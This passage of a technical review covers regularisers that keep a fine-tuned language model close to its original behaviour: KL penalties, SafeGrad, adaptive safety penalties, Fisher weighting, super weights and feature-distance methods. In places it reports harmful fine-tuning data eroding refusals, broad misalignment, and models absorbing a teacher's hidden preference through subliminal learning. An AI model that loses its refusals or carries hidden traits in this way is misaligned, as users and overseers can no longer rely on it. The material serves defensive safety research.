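All of those penalties used the fine-tuning data as their inputs. The best overall method that Kaczér and colleagues tested had no KL term. It added 5% more training examples, drawn from ordinary data and chosen because deliberately misaligned models predicted their answers much worse than the original model did. In the smaller model, this cut general misalignment to between 0.3% and 1.5% and left narrow learning intact, although more answers were incoherent than with KL. Well-chosen inputs can evidently prevent much of the misalignment even without a KL penalty.

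*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a KL penalty on chosen inputs. The setting is a company that fine-tunes a chat model on a customer's data, some of which may be harmful. The company keeps a small set of safety examples, usually 100, and computes forward KL to the original model on those.

1. Compute g, the gradient of the task loss on the customer's data, and h, the gradient of the KL on the safety examples.
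2. If g · h is negative, a step that lowers the task loss would raise the safety KL. Remove the conflicting part by replacing g with g − (g · h/‖h‖²)h.
3. Update the weights using g + ρh, where ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

Under the quadratic approximation, h is about Fδ near the reference, with F computed on the safety examples. At the start h is zero, so there is nothing to remove. As the model moves, the method blocks steps that would take it further in directions to which its safety behaviour is sensitive.

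Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 sentiment-classification examples with a varying share of harmful data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Method | 5% harmful data | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
| Safety examples mixed into the training data | 3.1 | 24.2 | 37.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

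Average accuracy on the sentiment task was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. KL was especially useful when safety examples were scarce. With only ten, 4.6% of SafeGrad's replies were unsafe, compared with 31.5% when KL was replaced by the ordinary loss on the written refusals. The ordinary loss uses only the correct token at each position, while KL uses the reference model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Both versions also remove conflicting gradients, so this comparison doesn't show how well KL would work without that step.

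With a separate reference model, the KL version of SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours (memory use multiplied by running time), compared with 14.4 for SafeGrad with the ordinary loss and 7.3 for plain fine-tuning. When 20% of the data was harmful, 4.4% of the KL version's replies were unsafe, compared with 11.7% with the ordinary loss.

The experiment doesn't fully answer the objection about unmeasured inputs, because the safety examples, the harmful training data and the test prompts all came from versions of the same collection, BeaverTails. It is encouraging that ten or twenty examples covered the test prompts so well, but a stronger test would use kinds of harm that the safety examples don't include.

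### Adjusting the strength during training

A fixed λ holds back harmless examples as much as dangerous ones. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary it with an estimate s of how risky each example or batch is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is

(1 − β) · task loss + β · reverse KL, with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

The KL term has one ninth the weight of the task loss at β = 0.1 and nine times its weight at β = 0.9. One version gets s from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before the model starts to reply. The other uses a separate language model to judge the replies.

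Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion weights for 20 passes over 300 harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, 96% to 97% of harmful requests succeeded. With a fixed constraint, used as a baseline, 4% to 14% succeeded. With the adaptive penalty, 2% to 9% did, close to the original models' rates. The adaptive penalty's largest gain over the fixed constraint was for Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.7% to 5.7%, and there was no gain for Llama 3.2 3B. Across five safety benchmarks, the average harmfulness score was 0.629 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.089 for the fixed constraint and 0.065 for the adaptive penalty.

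Most of the improvement therefore came from having a constraint at all. This test also suits the method, because every example is harmful and the ideal outcome is to learn almost nothing from them. Training data that look safe are a harder case. If harmless data weaken refusals, or the harmful advice is subtle, s may be low even though the model needs a strong constraint, and the protection then depends mostly on β_min.

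The timing of a KL penalty can also matter. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick up a teacher model's hidden preference, such as a favourite animal, from training data that never mentions it. They kept a forward KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then reduced it steadily to zero. When the data were worked solutions to mathematics problems, the average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.3 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.9 points with the penalty. Mathematics accuracy rose by an average of 23 points without the penalty and 22 with it, though for Llama 3 8B the gain dropped from 35 points to 28.

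In the same study, penalties concentrated early in training gave a better trade-off than a constant one, and penalties concentrated at the end did worse. This seems to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding that broad misalignment emerges soon after the penalty ends. However, the two studies measure different behaviours, and Yanagisawa and colleagues average the animal's probability over all of training, including the period when the penalty was strongest. The average could hide some return of the preference near the end, so an early penalty may not be enough for safety training.

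### Drift across many behaviours

Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on mathematics or programming and measured changes in a wider range of behaviours than refusals, including truthfulness, bias, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence) and willingness to accept correction. Some runs had a KL penalty computed on the mathematics and programming examples, so they also test whether the penalty protects behaviour on other kinds of prompt. The table covers two models with 3 billion weights, with 112 measurements at each penalty strength. "Equivalent" counts the measurements that a statistical test placed within 5 percentage points of the original model.

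| KL coefficient | Average change (percentage points) | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 46 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, so the protection spread only partly. Each configuration had a single run, and the comparison doesn't hold task accuracy fixed, so some of the improvement may come from learning less of the new task.

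Reinforcement learning, with a KL coefficient of only 0.005, changed these behaviours less than any of the penalised fine-tuning runs did. The average change across the study's four models was 1.5 points, compared with 5.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Such a small coefficient is unlikely to explain most of that gap, which is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting even without a penalty. Whether output KL predicts how much a model forgets is a separate question from whether penalising it helps.

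Ordinary fine-tuning caused improvements about as often as losses, and the penalty reduced both. The penalty would also keep a model that started out with poor truthfulness near that level. If the reference behaves badly on some prompts, a developer who wants to keep the rest of its behaviour has to leave those prompts out of the penalty or use a better reference for them.

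## Why equal weight distances give unequal changes in behaviour

A uniform penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every update of a given length, whatever the update does to the outputs. The eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix F show how much those effects can differ. If δ_i is the component of the update along eigenvector i, and μ_i is the matching eigenvalue, the quadratic form becomes

½ δᵀFδ = ½ Σ_i μ_i δ_i²

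with no cross terms. For a small update of length r, output KL therefore lies anywhere between ½μ_min r² and ½μ_max r², depending on its direction.

In the model with log-odds 10a + 0.1b, the Fisher matrix has eigenvalues of about 25 and exactly 0, and a small step along a produces 10,000 times the KL of an equal step along b. If we limit only the length of the update, we must keep it below about 0.028 to guarantee a KL below 0.01, although b alone could change by about 2.8 before reaching that KL. Raising the limit to 2.8 would also let a change by 2.8, which would make one outcome almost certain and give a forward KL of about 13.

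### The spread of eigenvalues in real networks

Theory predicts that the eigenvalues of F are extremely spread out in wide networks with random weights. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, analysed fully connected networks with M units per layer. As M grows, the mean eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/M, while the largest grows in proportion to M. The expected KL of a random step depends on the mean eigenvalue, so a step of the same length along the steepest eigenvector has a KL larger by a factor of order M². The number of eigenvalues above any fixed threshold grows at most in proportion to M, while the number of weights grows as M², so most directions are nearly flat and a few are very steep.

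Those networks are untrained, but trained language models show a wide spread too. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens and estimated the eigenvalues of its Gauss–Newton matrix. For next-token prediction, this matrix equals F on the same text. They used the Lanczos method, which builds a small matrix with similar eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the large matrix, without storing the large matrix. After m multiplications, the method can resolve eigenvalues down to roughly 1/m² of the largest, so with 1,200 multiplications they could follow the spectrum over about six orders of magnitude.

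In the runs with small and medium batches, there were about as many of the steepest directions as tokens in the vocabulary (8,192). They lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's final activations into logits. Beyond these, the eigenvalues followed a power law, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to 1/i^0.96. Each tenfold range of i contains ten times as many eigenvalues as the one before, but they are about nine times smaller, so it adds about as much to the sum of the eigenvalues. The flatter directions therefore contribute much of that sum, and a low-rank penalty that keeps only the steepest eigenvectors would leave their contribution out.

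Evidence from larger models is much coarser. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated a spectrum for an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, but used only ten multiplications, which by the same rule of thumb resolves eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest. The paper also measured the Hessian of the loss instead of F, and that Hessian had large negative eigenvalues, which F cannot have.

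### Why training moves in the sensitive directions

The uneven spectrum would matter less if training moved the weights at random, since few random updates lie close to the steepest directions. But the gradient of the task loss reaches the weights through the logits:

g = E[ Jᵀ(q − e_y) ]

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits, q is the vector of the model's probabilities, e_y is the one-hot vector for the correct token, and the average is over the training data. If moving the weights in a direction v changes no logit on the training inputs, then Jv = 0, so the gradient g satisfies gᵀv = 0. The gradient therefore lies in the row space of J, and a gradient step has no component along v.

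The gradient also tends to be larger in directions where the outputs are more sensitive. If the labels were sampled from the model's own predictions, the mean squared per-example gradient along eigenvector i would equal μ_i. This equality doesn't hold for real labels, but Meterez and colleagues found a similar relationship when they rescaled the weights as Adam does and measured the gradient along each eigenvector. In the power-law part of the spectrum, the squared gradient fell only slightly faster than the eigenvalue. If their fits hold from the 100,000th direction to the 10-millionth, the eigenvalue falls by a factor of about 80 over that range and the squared gradient by a factor of about 170.

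The two penalties respond to such a gradient very differently. For a small step, the task loss changes by gᵀδ. Minimising gᵀδ plus (α/2)‖δ‖² gives the step

δ = −g/α

while minimising gᵀδ plus (λ/2)δᵀFδ gives

δ = −F⁻¹g/λ

Along eigenvector i, the uniform step is −g_i/α and the Fisher-weighted step is −g_i/(λμ_i). They contribute ½μ_i g_i²/α² and ½g_i²/(λ²μ_i) to the KL, respectively. With the fitted exponents, the uniform step's contribution falls by a factor of about 14,000 between the 100,000th direction and the 10-millionth, while the Fisher-weighted step's only halves. A much larger share of the uniform step's KL therefore comes from the steep directions. This is why the Fisher-weighted penalty allowed far more progress on the new task for the same change in the old outputs in the earlier two-weight example.

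F⁻¹ does not exist when F has a zero eigenvalue, and very small eigenvalues make the step very large. Adding a small constant ε to each diagonal entry of F fixes both problems, and is the same safeguard used earlier for inputs that nobody thought to include. Optimisation researchers call this damping.

Weighting the penalty by F does not always help. If the new task were to make the first outcome more likely, the gradient in the two-weight model would be proportional to (10, 0.1). This is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, so both penalties would give steps in the same direction. The row-space argument also concerns the new task's inputs, whereas F should be computed from the inputs on which we want to preserve behaviour. If old and new behaviour depended on separate weights, we would have no reason to expect the gradient to favour directions that matter for the old behaviour.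 However, Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that related tasks often share sensitive directions.

### Moving the weights without changing the function

Some weight updates leave the output unchanged on every input. Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko (2017), in *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks*, point out that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. The length of the weight vector is also not a property of the function. The paper proves that computing the function's size exactly from the weights is NP-hard for ReLU networks with four or more layers, so a quick exact formula almost certainly does not exist. But one can estimate both the function's size and output KL by running the network on sample inputs.

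Rescaling gives a continuous family of updates that change the weights but not the network's output. Multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive c also multiplies its output by c. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) shows that we can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function the network computes, using a different c for each neuron. In the earlier unit w₂ · max(0, w₁x), rescaling can move the weights a long way with no change in KL.

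Rescaling also changes how sensitive the function is to later updates. For a positive input x, the derivative of the unit's output is w₂x with respect to w₁, and w₁x with respect to w₂. These are equal at w₁ = w₂ = 1, but at w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1, a small step in w₂ changes the output 100 times as much as an equal step in w₁. The unit's largest Fisher eigenvalue is proportional to w₁² + w₂², so this rescaling raises it fifty-fold without changing the function.

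Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used these symmetries to build equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharp minima, challenging the theory that flat minima explain why networks generalise well. Rescaling can change many measures of flatness arbitrarily without affecting generalisation (*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, 2021). The protection that anchoring provides at a given α therefore depends on the scale at which pretraining happened to leave each neuron.

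Attention layers also have a symmetry. An attention head scores how relevant one token is to another using the product W_QᵀW_K of its query and key matrices. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves this product the same. Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight changes no attention score, but it moves the weights by a squared distance of ‖W_Q‖² + ¼‖W_K‖². In a head with 64 dimensions, A has 4,096 entries that we can choose almost freely. Rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, restrict A to 64 free numbers per head.

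How much these symmetries matter depends on the training method. The loss is constant along a symmetry, so its gradient has no component in that direction, and plain gradient descent with small steps hardly moves the weights along it. Adam's rescaling, weight decay and random noise can all do so. This may partly explain why, in Schweighofer and colleagues' experiments, evolution strategies ended much further from the reference weights than GRPO at about the same output KL.

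### Single weights that a model cannot do without

Conversely, a short update can ruin a model. Yu and colleagues identified "super weights", individual weights whose removal makes a language model nearly useless. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set these weights to zero in five models and tested them on four-choice school science questions. Zeroing a single weight in Mistral 7B cut its accuracy from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the rate for guessing. Zeroing three weights had the same effect on Llama 3 8B. Zeroing two weights in OLMo 7B reduced its accuracy less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, but raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.6 to about 42,000.

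Zeroing two weights in the smaller OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. The largest weights in that model have a magnitude of about 0.83, so zeroing two of them is an update with a squared length of at most 1.4. Moving all 1.28 billion weights by 0.00003 each would incur about the same uniform penalty.

The importance of these weights does not come from their size. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found in the same type of layer, and the scores hardly changed. The largest weights in Qwen 2.5 1.5B have a magnitude of about 1.2, so zeroing them probably moved the model farther in weight space than the update that badly damaged OLMo-1B, yet Qwen's perplexity stayed at 12.21. These five models may still have super weights elsewhere, because Subramanian and colleagues did not check them for activation spikes, which Yu and colleagues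 had used to locate super weights.

Fine-tuning rarely sets a weight to zero, but smaller changes can also damage a model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 weights at or near the top of their ranking in OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once.

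They argue that super weights have curvature M² times larger than usual, for some large M, and that optimisers like Adam shrink the updates to these weights by a factor of M. If the gradient for such a weight is also M times larger, Adam's reduction only brings the step back to ordinary size. That step still produces M² times the usual KL, because the weight has M² times the Fisher information. A uniform penalty restrains every weight equally, whereas a Fisher-weighted one would restrain this weight M² times as strongly.

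### Weight distance and function distance during training

These are all extreme cases, so weight distance might still track changes in the function over an ordinary training run. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording tested this in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (2018), using a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They compared the Euclidean distance between the weights of two snapshots with the function distance, defined as the root mean squared difference between the snapshots' output probabilities.

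Early in training, a given movement of the weights changed the outputs more than it did later. The ratio of output change to weight change settled only around the time that test error stopped improving. For most of training, the outputs tended to change less in epochs (full passes through the data) when the weights moved more. Batch normalisation and weight decay affected some of these trends, but the ratio still changed without them.

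The results are more favourable to a penalty on distance from a fixed starting point. Distance from the initial weights had a clean, positive relationship with distance from the initial function, although the slope changed. Fine-tuning also starts from a trained network, and the ratio was steady late in training. Weight distance may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much the outputs have changed within a single run, but it is a poor way to compare stages or methods.

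Networks from different training runs can be far apart in weights but close in function. Benjamin and colleagues trained three networks from different random initialisations on 5,000 images. The weights started far apart and moved further apart, but the networks began with roughly the same function and followed nearly the same path in function space early in training.

They also tried penalising function distance. A small network learned eight shuffled-pixel digit tasks in a row, like those in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiment, while a penalty held its outputs near their old values on 1,024 stored examples. This preserved accuracy on the first task better than elastic weight consolidation or retraining on the stored examples, but worse than Synaptic Intelligence, which scales the penalty on each squared weight change by how much that weight contributed to reducing earlier losses. A penalty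 on weight changes can therefore compete with a penalty on outputs if it is scaled well for each weight, at least on tasks as simple as these.

### Closer features with more distant weights

A more recent method, LDIFS, penalises distance in a model's internal activations, or features. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on ten classification tasks, one at a time. CLIP had learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs. LDIFS adds a penalty on the mean squared distance between the new and original encoders' features, taken from several layers and computed only on the fine-tuning images.

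To measure forgetting, they froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on its features for each of the other datasets, and compared its accuracy with that of one trained on the original features. This tests whether the information is still easy to read from the features, even if the old output layer no longer fits them.

All three methods in the table start with an output layer that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on frozen features. The last row shows the average result across all ten tasks.

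| Fine-tuning task | New-task accuracy (%): no penalty | L2-SP | LDIFS | Change on other datasets (points): no penalty | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 84.95 | 83.87 | 85.26 | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.41 | 86.94 | 88.99 | −0.11 | +1.03 | +0.86 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.87 | 98.20 | 98.22 | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.53 | 95.00 | 97.81 | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
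| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.50 | 96.54 | 96.95 | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| ImageNet | 82.12 | 80.78 | 82.21 | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| Average of all ten | 91.6 | 90.7 | 91.7 | −2.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

L2-SP caused less forgetting than any other existing fine-tuning method in the study, and it beat LDIFS on cars and CIFAR-100. On average, it closed more than four fifths of the gap in forgetting between fine-tuning without a penalty and LDIFS. Unlike LDIFS, it also lowered accuracy on the new tasks, by about 0.9 points. A stronger penalty might reduce forgetting further, but would probably lower that accuracy even more.

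L2-SP also depended more than LDIFS on how the output layer was initialised. When that layer started from CLIP's encodings of the class names, without being trained first, the average change on other datasets was −1.6 points with L2-SP and +0.5 with LDIFS. This is probably because a poorly fitted output layer sends large gradients back through the encoder early in training.

After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, LDIFS left the weights further from the reference than L2-SP did, though nearer than fine-tuning without a penalty. Yet its features were the closest of all, and they also stayed close on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, even though the penalty used only EuroSAT images. If weight distance determined forgetting, L2-SP should have forgotten less than LDIFS, but it lost 0.85 points on the other datasets while LDIFS gained 1.32.

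Mukhoti and colleagues also fine-tuned nine other models on ImageNet, including larger versions of CLIP and models trained only on images. Fine-tuning with LDIFS caused the least forgetting in every case, followed by L2-SP.

Feature distance still differs from output KL, because outputs can be more sensitive to some feature changes than to others. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) analyses the matrix that measures this sensitivity in wide networks. As the width M grows, the matrix's mean eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/M while its largest stays about the same size. The ratio of largest to mean therefore grows in proportion to M, whereas the same ratio for the weights grows in proportion to M². This difference may help explain why feature distance is the better proxy, although the theory does not describe a trained CLIP model.

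### A separate strength for each layer

A cheap partial repair is to give each layer ℓ its own constant:

½ Σ_ℓ α_ℓ ‖δ_ℓ‖²

This needs only one extra number per layer. One option is to make α_ℓ inversely proportional to the squared length of the layer's reference weights, so that the penalty measures relative change. If we multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10, the penalty on corresponding updates then stays the same, although moving between these two equivalent networks still incurs a penalty. Another option is to make α_ℓ proportional to the layer's average Fisher eigenvalue, which penalises changes to sensitive layers more heavily. In the two-weight model, if each weight were its own layer, this second option would reproduce the Fisher diagonal.

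Giving each layer its own penalty strength cannot correct for differences within a layer. In Meterez and colleagues' model, the unembedding layer has about 8.4 million weights, but only around 8,000 of its directions are in the steep part of the spectrum. A penalty strong enough to protect those directions would also restrain the other 99.9%. Below the steep part, the eigenvectors were spread across all layer types roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each type, so no layer stood out as the one to protect. Super weights are an even clearer case, since one weight can matter far more than millions of others in the same matrix.

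Meterez and colleagues scaled each layer by its own learning-rate multiplier before measuring the spectrum, and it still covered six orders of magnitude. Rescaling every weight separately, as Adam does, left the exponent of the power law unchanged. At small batch sizes, Adam scales by roughly the square root of a diagonal Fisher estimate, so weighting by the full estimate, without the square root, might flatten the spectrum more.

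A sum of separate penalties also omits the interactions between layers. Granziol and Juarev measured these by multiplying the Hessian by a random vector that covered every layer, then repeating the calculation with the entries outside one layer set to zero. Without interactions, the two results for that layer would agree. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 28 layers, they differed by 94% of the full result's length, and their average cosine similarity was 0.31. Roughly a tenth of the squared length therefore came from the layer itself, and the other 27 layers contributed about 3% each, so many weak interactions can together outweigh the layer's own effect.

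For a 1.3-billion-weight coding model after fine-tuning, the average cosine similarity was only 0.004. That result may be partly numerical error. The absolute differences averaged 0.004, which is below the typical error of around 0.01 that Granziol and Juarev give for their method in 16-bit arithmetic, and the fine-tuning used mixed precision. The Qwen differences averaged 0.08, which is harder to attribute to rounding. Both tests used the Hessian of the loss, so the interactions in F could be weaker or stronger.

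## Where the link between weight distance and KL breaks down

The formula ½ δᵀFδ comes from a second-order expansion at the reference weights, and useful training can move a model too far for the expansion to be accurate. Some of the error comes from softmax, which is nonlinear, and some from the network, whose logits are not linear in its weights. Training also changes the text the model writes, and so the contexts in which its predictions matter.

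### Large shifts and rare outputs

When a prediction has two outcomes, one with probability p, the quadratic form for a shift of u in the log-odds is ½p(1 − p)u². For large shifts from even odds, this is far above the actual KL, as in the two-weight model. Forward KL eventually grows only in proportion to u, and reverse KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.693, because each outcome has probability one half under the reference. A Fisher-weighted penalty therefore restrains such changes more than a KL penalty would, and the extra restraint mainly slows learning.

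The quadratic form can also underestimate KL, which is more worrying for safety. Suppose earlier training reduced the probability of some behaviour to 0.001, and further training brings it back to 0.5. The log-odds rise by 6.91, but p(1 − p) at the reference is only 0.000999, so the quadratic form is 0.024. Forward KL is 0.69 and reverse KL is 2.76.

| Change in probability | Shift in log-odds | Quadratic form | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
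|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9997 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 3.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 6.91 | 0.024 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

When the behaviour's probability p reaches 50%, p(1 − p) has risen to 0.25, about 250 times its original value, but a Fisher matrix computed once at the reference does not reflect this increase. The same happens when training lowers the probability of a refusal from 99.9% to 50%.

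Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for producing the rare output and uses a penalty constant of 0.5. The best policy raises the output's probability from 0.1% to 0.73% with reverse KL as the penalty, to 50% with forward KL, and to 99.4% with the fixed quadratic form. The quadratic penalty barely limits the increase. Forward KL also limits it poorly, because it averages over outputs from the reference, which almost never produces this one.

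### How large a logit change is too large

We can bound the error from softmax. Let u be the vector of changes in the logits, and let R be its range, the largest entry minus the smallest. R is also the largest change in log-odds between any two tokens. Sun and colleagues base their account of KL on these pairwise changes.

Imagine the logits moving in a straight line from z to z + u, and let t be the fraction of the way they have gone. Let V(t) be the variance of the entries of u when we draw tokens from the distribution at that point. At the reference, V(0) = uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)u. Taylor's theorem, with its remainder written as an integral, gives both directions of KL exactly:

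forward KL = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) V(t) dt

reverse KL = ∫₀¹ t V(t) dt

If the variance V stayed constant, forward and reverse KL would both equal ½V(0), the usual quadratic form. Forward KL gives more weight to the variance near the reference, and reverse KL to the variance near the trained model. In the example that ends at 50%, the variance rises from 0.05 to 11.9 along the way, so reverse KL is much larger than forward KL.

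The rate of change of V is the third central moment of the entries of u. No entry is further than R from the mean, so this third moment is at most R · V(t) in size. V therefore cannot grow or shrink faster than exponentially at rate R:

V(0) e^(−Rt) ≤ V(t) ≤ V(0) e^(Rt)

Putting these limits into the integral for forward KL gives

V(0) · (e^(−R) + R − 1)/R² ≤ forward KL ≤ V(0) · (e^R − R − 1)/R²

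For reverse KL, the lower factor is (1 − (1 + R)e^(−R))/R² and the upper factor is (1 + (R − 1)e^R)/R². The table gives the factors that multiply V(0). The quadratic approximation sets these factors to 0.5.

| R | Forward KL: lowest | Highest | Reverse KL: lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
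| 2 | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 3.10 | 0.06 | 10.30 |

The approximation is within about 10% of forward KL when R is below roughly 0.28, meaning the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities changes by at most about 32%. At R = 4, the guarantee is almost useless.

Bach (2009), in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression*, used the same bound on the third derivative to derive the forward factors for models with two outcomes. In logistic regression the log-odds are linear in the weights, so R is at most the length of the longest input vector times the length of the update. The model with log-odds 10a + 0.1b has a single input vector of length about 10, so an update of length 0.1 keeps R at or below about 1. The Euclidean length of the update therefore limits how far KL can differ from the Fisher-weighted form. A deep network has no such simple limit, because its Jacobian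 changes as the weights move.

The limits describe the worst case, so a small R guarantees that the approximation is accurate, but it may also be accurate when R is large. For example, in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the logit of some token with negligible probability may change by 10. That makes R at least 10 even if the KL hardly changes.

Some models avoid this source of error. Flow matching models generate images or molecules by moving random noise along a learned velocity field. *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee, 2026) considers versions that also add random noise during the motion. If two models add the same amount, the KL between them is exactly half the squared difference between their velocities, scaled by the noise, summed over time and averaged over paths. The formula holds for differences of any size. However, the velocities are still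 nonlinear in the weights, and the average is over paths from one of the two models, so a change in those paths also affects the KL.

### Weights that start with no effect

The quadratic form can fail to approximate KL even for a small update if some weights have no first-order effect on the output. Suppose the log-odds of a two-outcome prediction are ab, and both weights are zero at the reference. The derivatives with respect to a and b are b and a, so both are zero there. The whole Fisher matrix is therefore zero, and so is a Fisher-weighted penalty for any update. But if a and b both move, the output changes, and KL is about (ab)²/8 when ab is small. Moving both weights to 1 gives a forward KL of 0.120. A uniform penalty would penalise this move, but it grows with the square of the step, whereas KL grows with the fourth power.

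Low-rank adaptation starts in a similar position. In its correction BA, B usually starts at zero so that the model initially behaves like the reference. The derivative of the output with respect to A contains a factor of B, so the Fisher block for A is zero at the start. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) shows the same thing in its formula for how training on one input affects the output on another, where the contribution from A is multiplied by B times its transpose.

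B has a first-order effect, so the Fisher matrix isn't zero everywhere, but it measures that effect with A fixed at its starting value. Suppose each factor is a single number, the log-odds are ba, and the reference has a = 1 and b = 0. If training moves a to 2 and b to 1, the log-odds rise to 2, and the forward KL is 0.43. The Fisher-weighted penalty counts only the change in b and gives 0.125. A simple fix is to compute the Fisher matrix for the full weight matrix and apply it to the product BA. In this example that gives 0.5, much closer to the actual KL.

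With ReLU units, the quadratic form can be zero even when the output changes substantially. Suppose the log-odds are 8 · max(0, w − 1) and the reference weight is w = 0.5. The unit is off, and small changes to w leave it off, so every derivative of KL at the reference is zero and adding higher-order terms would not help. Moving w to 1.5 switches the unit on and raises the log-odds to 4, which takes the probability from 50% to 98%. Forward KL is then 1.33 and reverse KL is 0.60, but the quadratic form is still zero.

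In both cases the Jacobian J changes as the weights move, so its value at the reference weights no longer predicts how the logits will respond. How much this matters in practice depends on how close the logits are to a linear function of the weights during fine-tuning.

### How nearly linear fine-tuning is

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained it on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and repeated each experiment on five samples of the data. They then built a linearised model, which adds the first-order change Jδ to the original outputs. They also checked whether the gradients stayed about the same, by comparing the neural tangent kernel (the table of inner products between the gradients for different inputs) before and after training.

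Fine-tuning was consistently close to linear on 8 of the 14 tasks, and the wording of the prompt mattered a lot. Malladi and colleagues turned each task into filling in a missing word, so a film review might end with "It was" and a blank for "great" or "terrible". Their theory predicts near-linear training when the prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining, because the model then has little to change. On sentiment classification with 16 examples per label, predicting from the fixed initial gradients gave 88.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, the fixed-gradient method gave 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

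Fixed gradients could solve a news classification task nearly as well as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam was still not close to linear. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to their learning-rate search, which selected the rate with the best accuracy even though it was larger than the task needed.

Their tests for linearity were also fairly loose. The linearised model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. If Jδ captured only half of the change in the logits, the quadratic form would be a quarter of the right size. They also allowed the kernel a relative change of up to 2, which is large given that exact linearity would keep the gradients fixed. Being "near-linear" by these tests therefore does not imply that ½ δᵀFδ estimates output KL accurately.

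Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tested whether penalising distance from the starting weights makes fine-tuning more linear. They fine-tuned the same RoBERTa model with low-rank adaptation and varied the strength of the L2 penalty. The table shows results for judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and classifying sentiment (SST-2). The KL here is between the fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart, so it measures departure from linearity, not distance from the reference.

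| Penalty strength | CoLA: weight distance | KL to linearised model | Accuracy (%) | SST-2: weight distance | KL to linearised model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3 |

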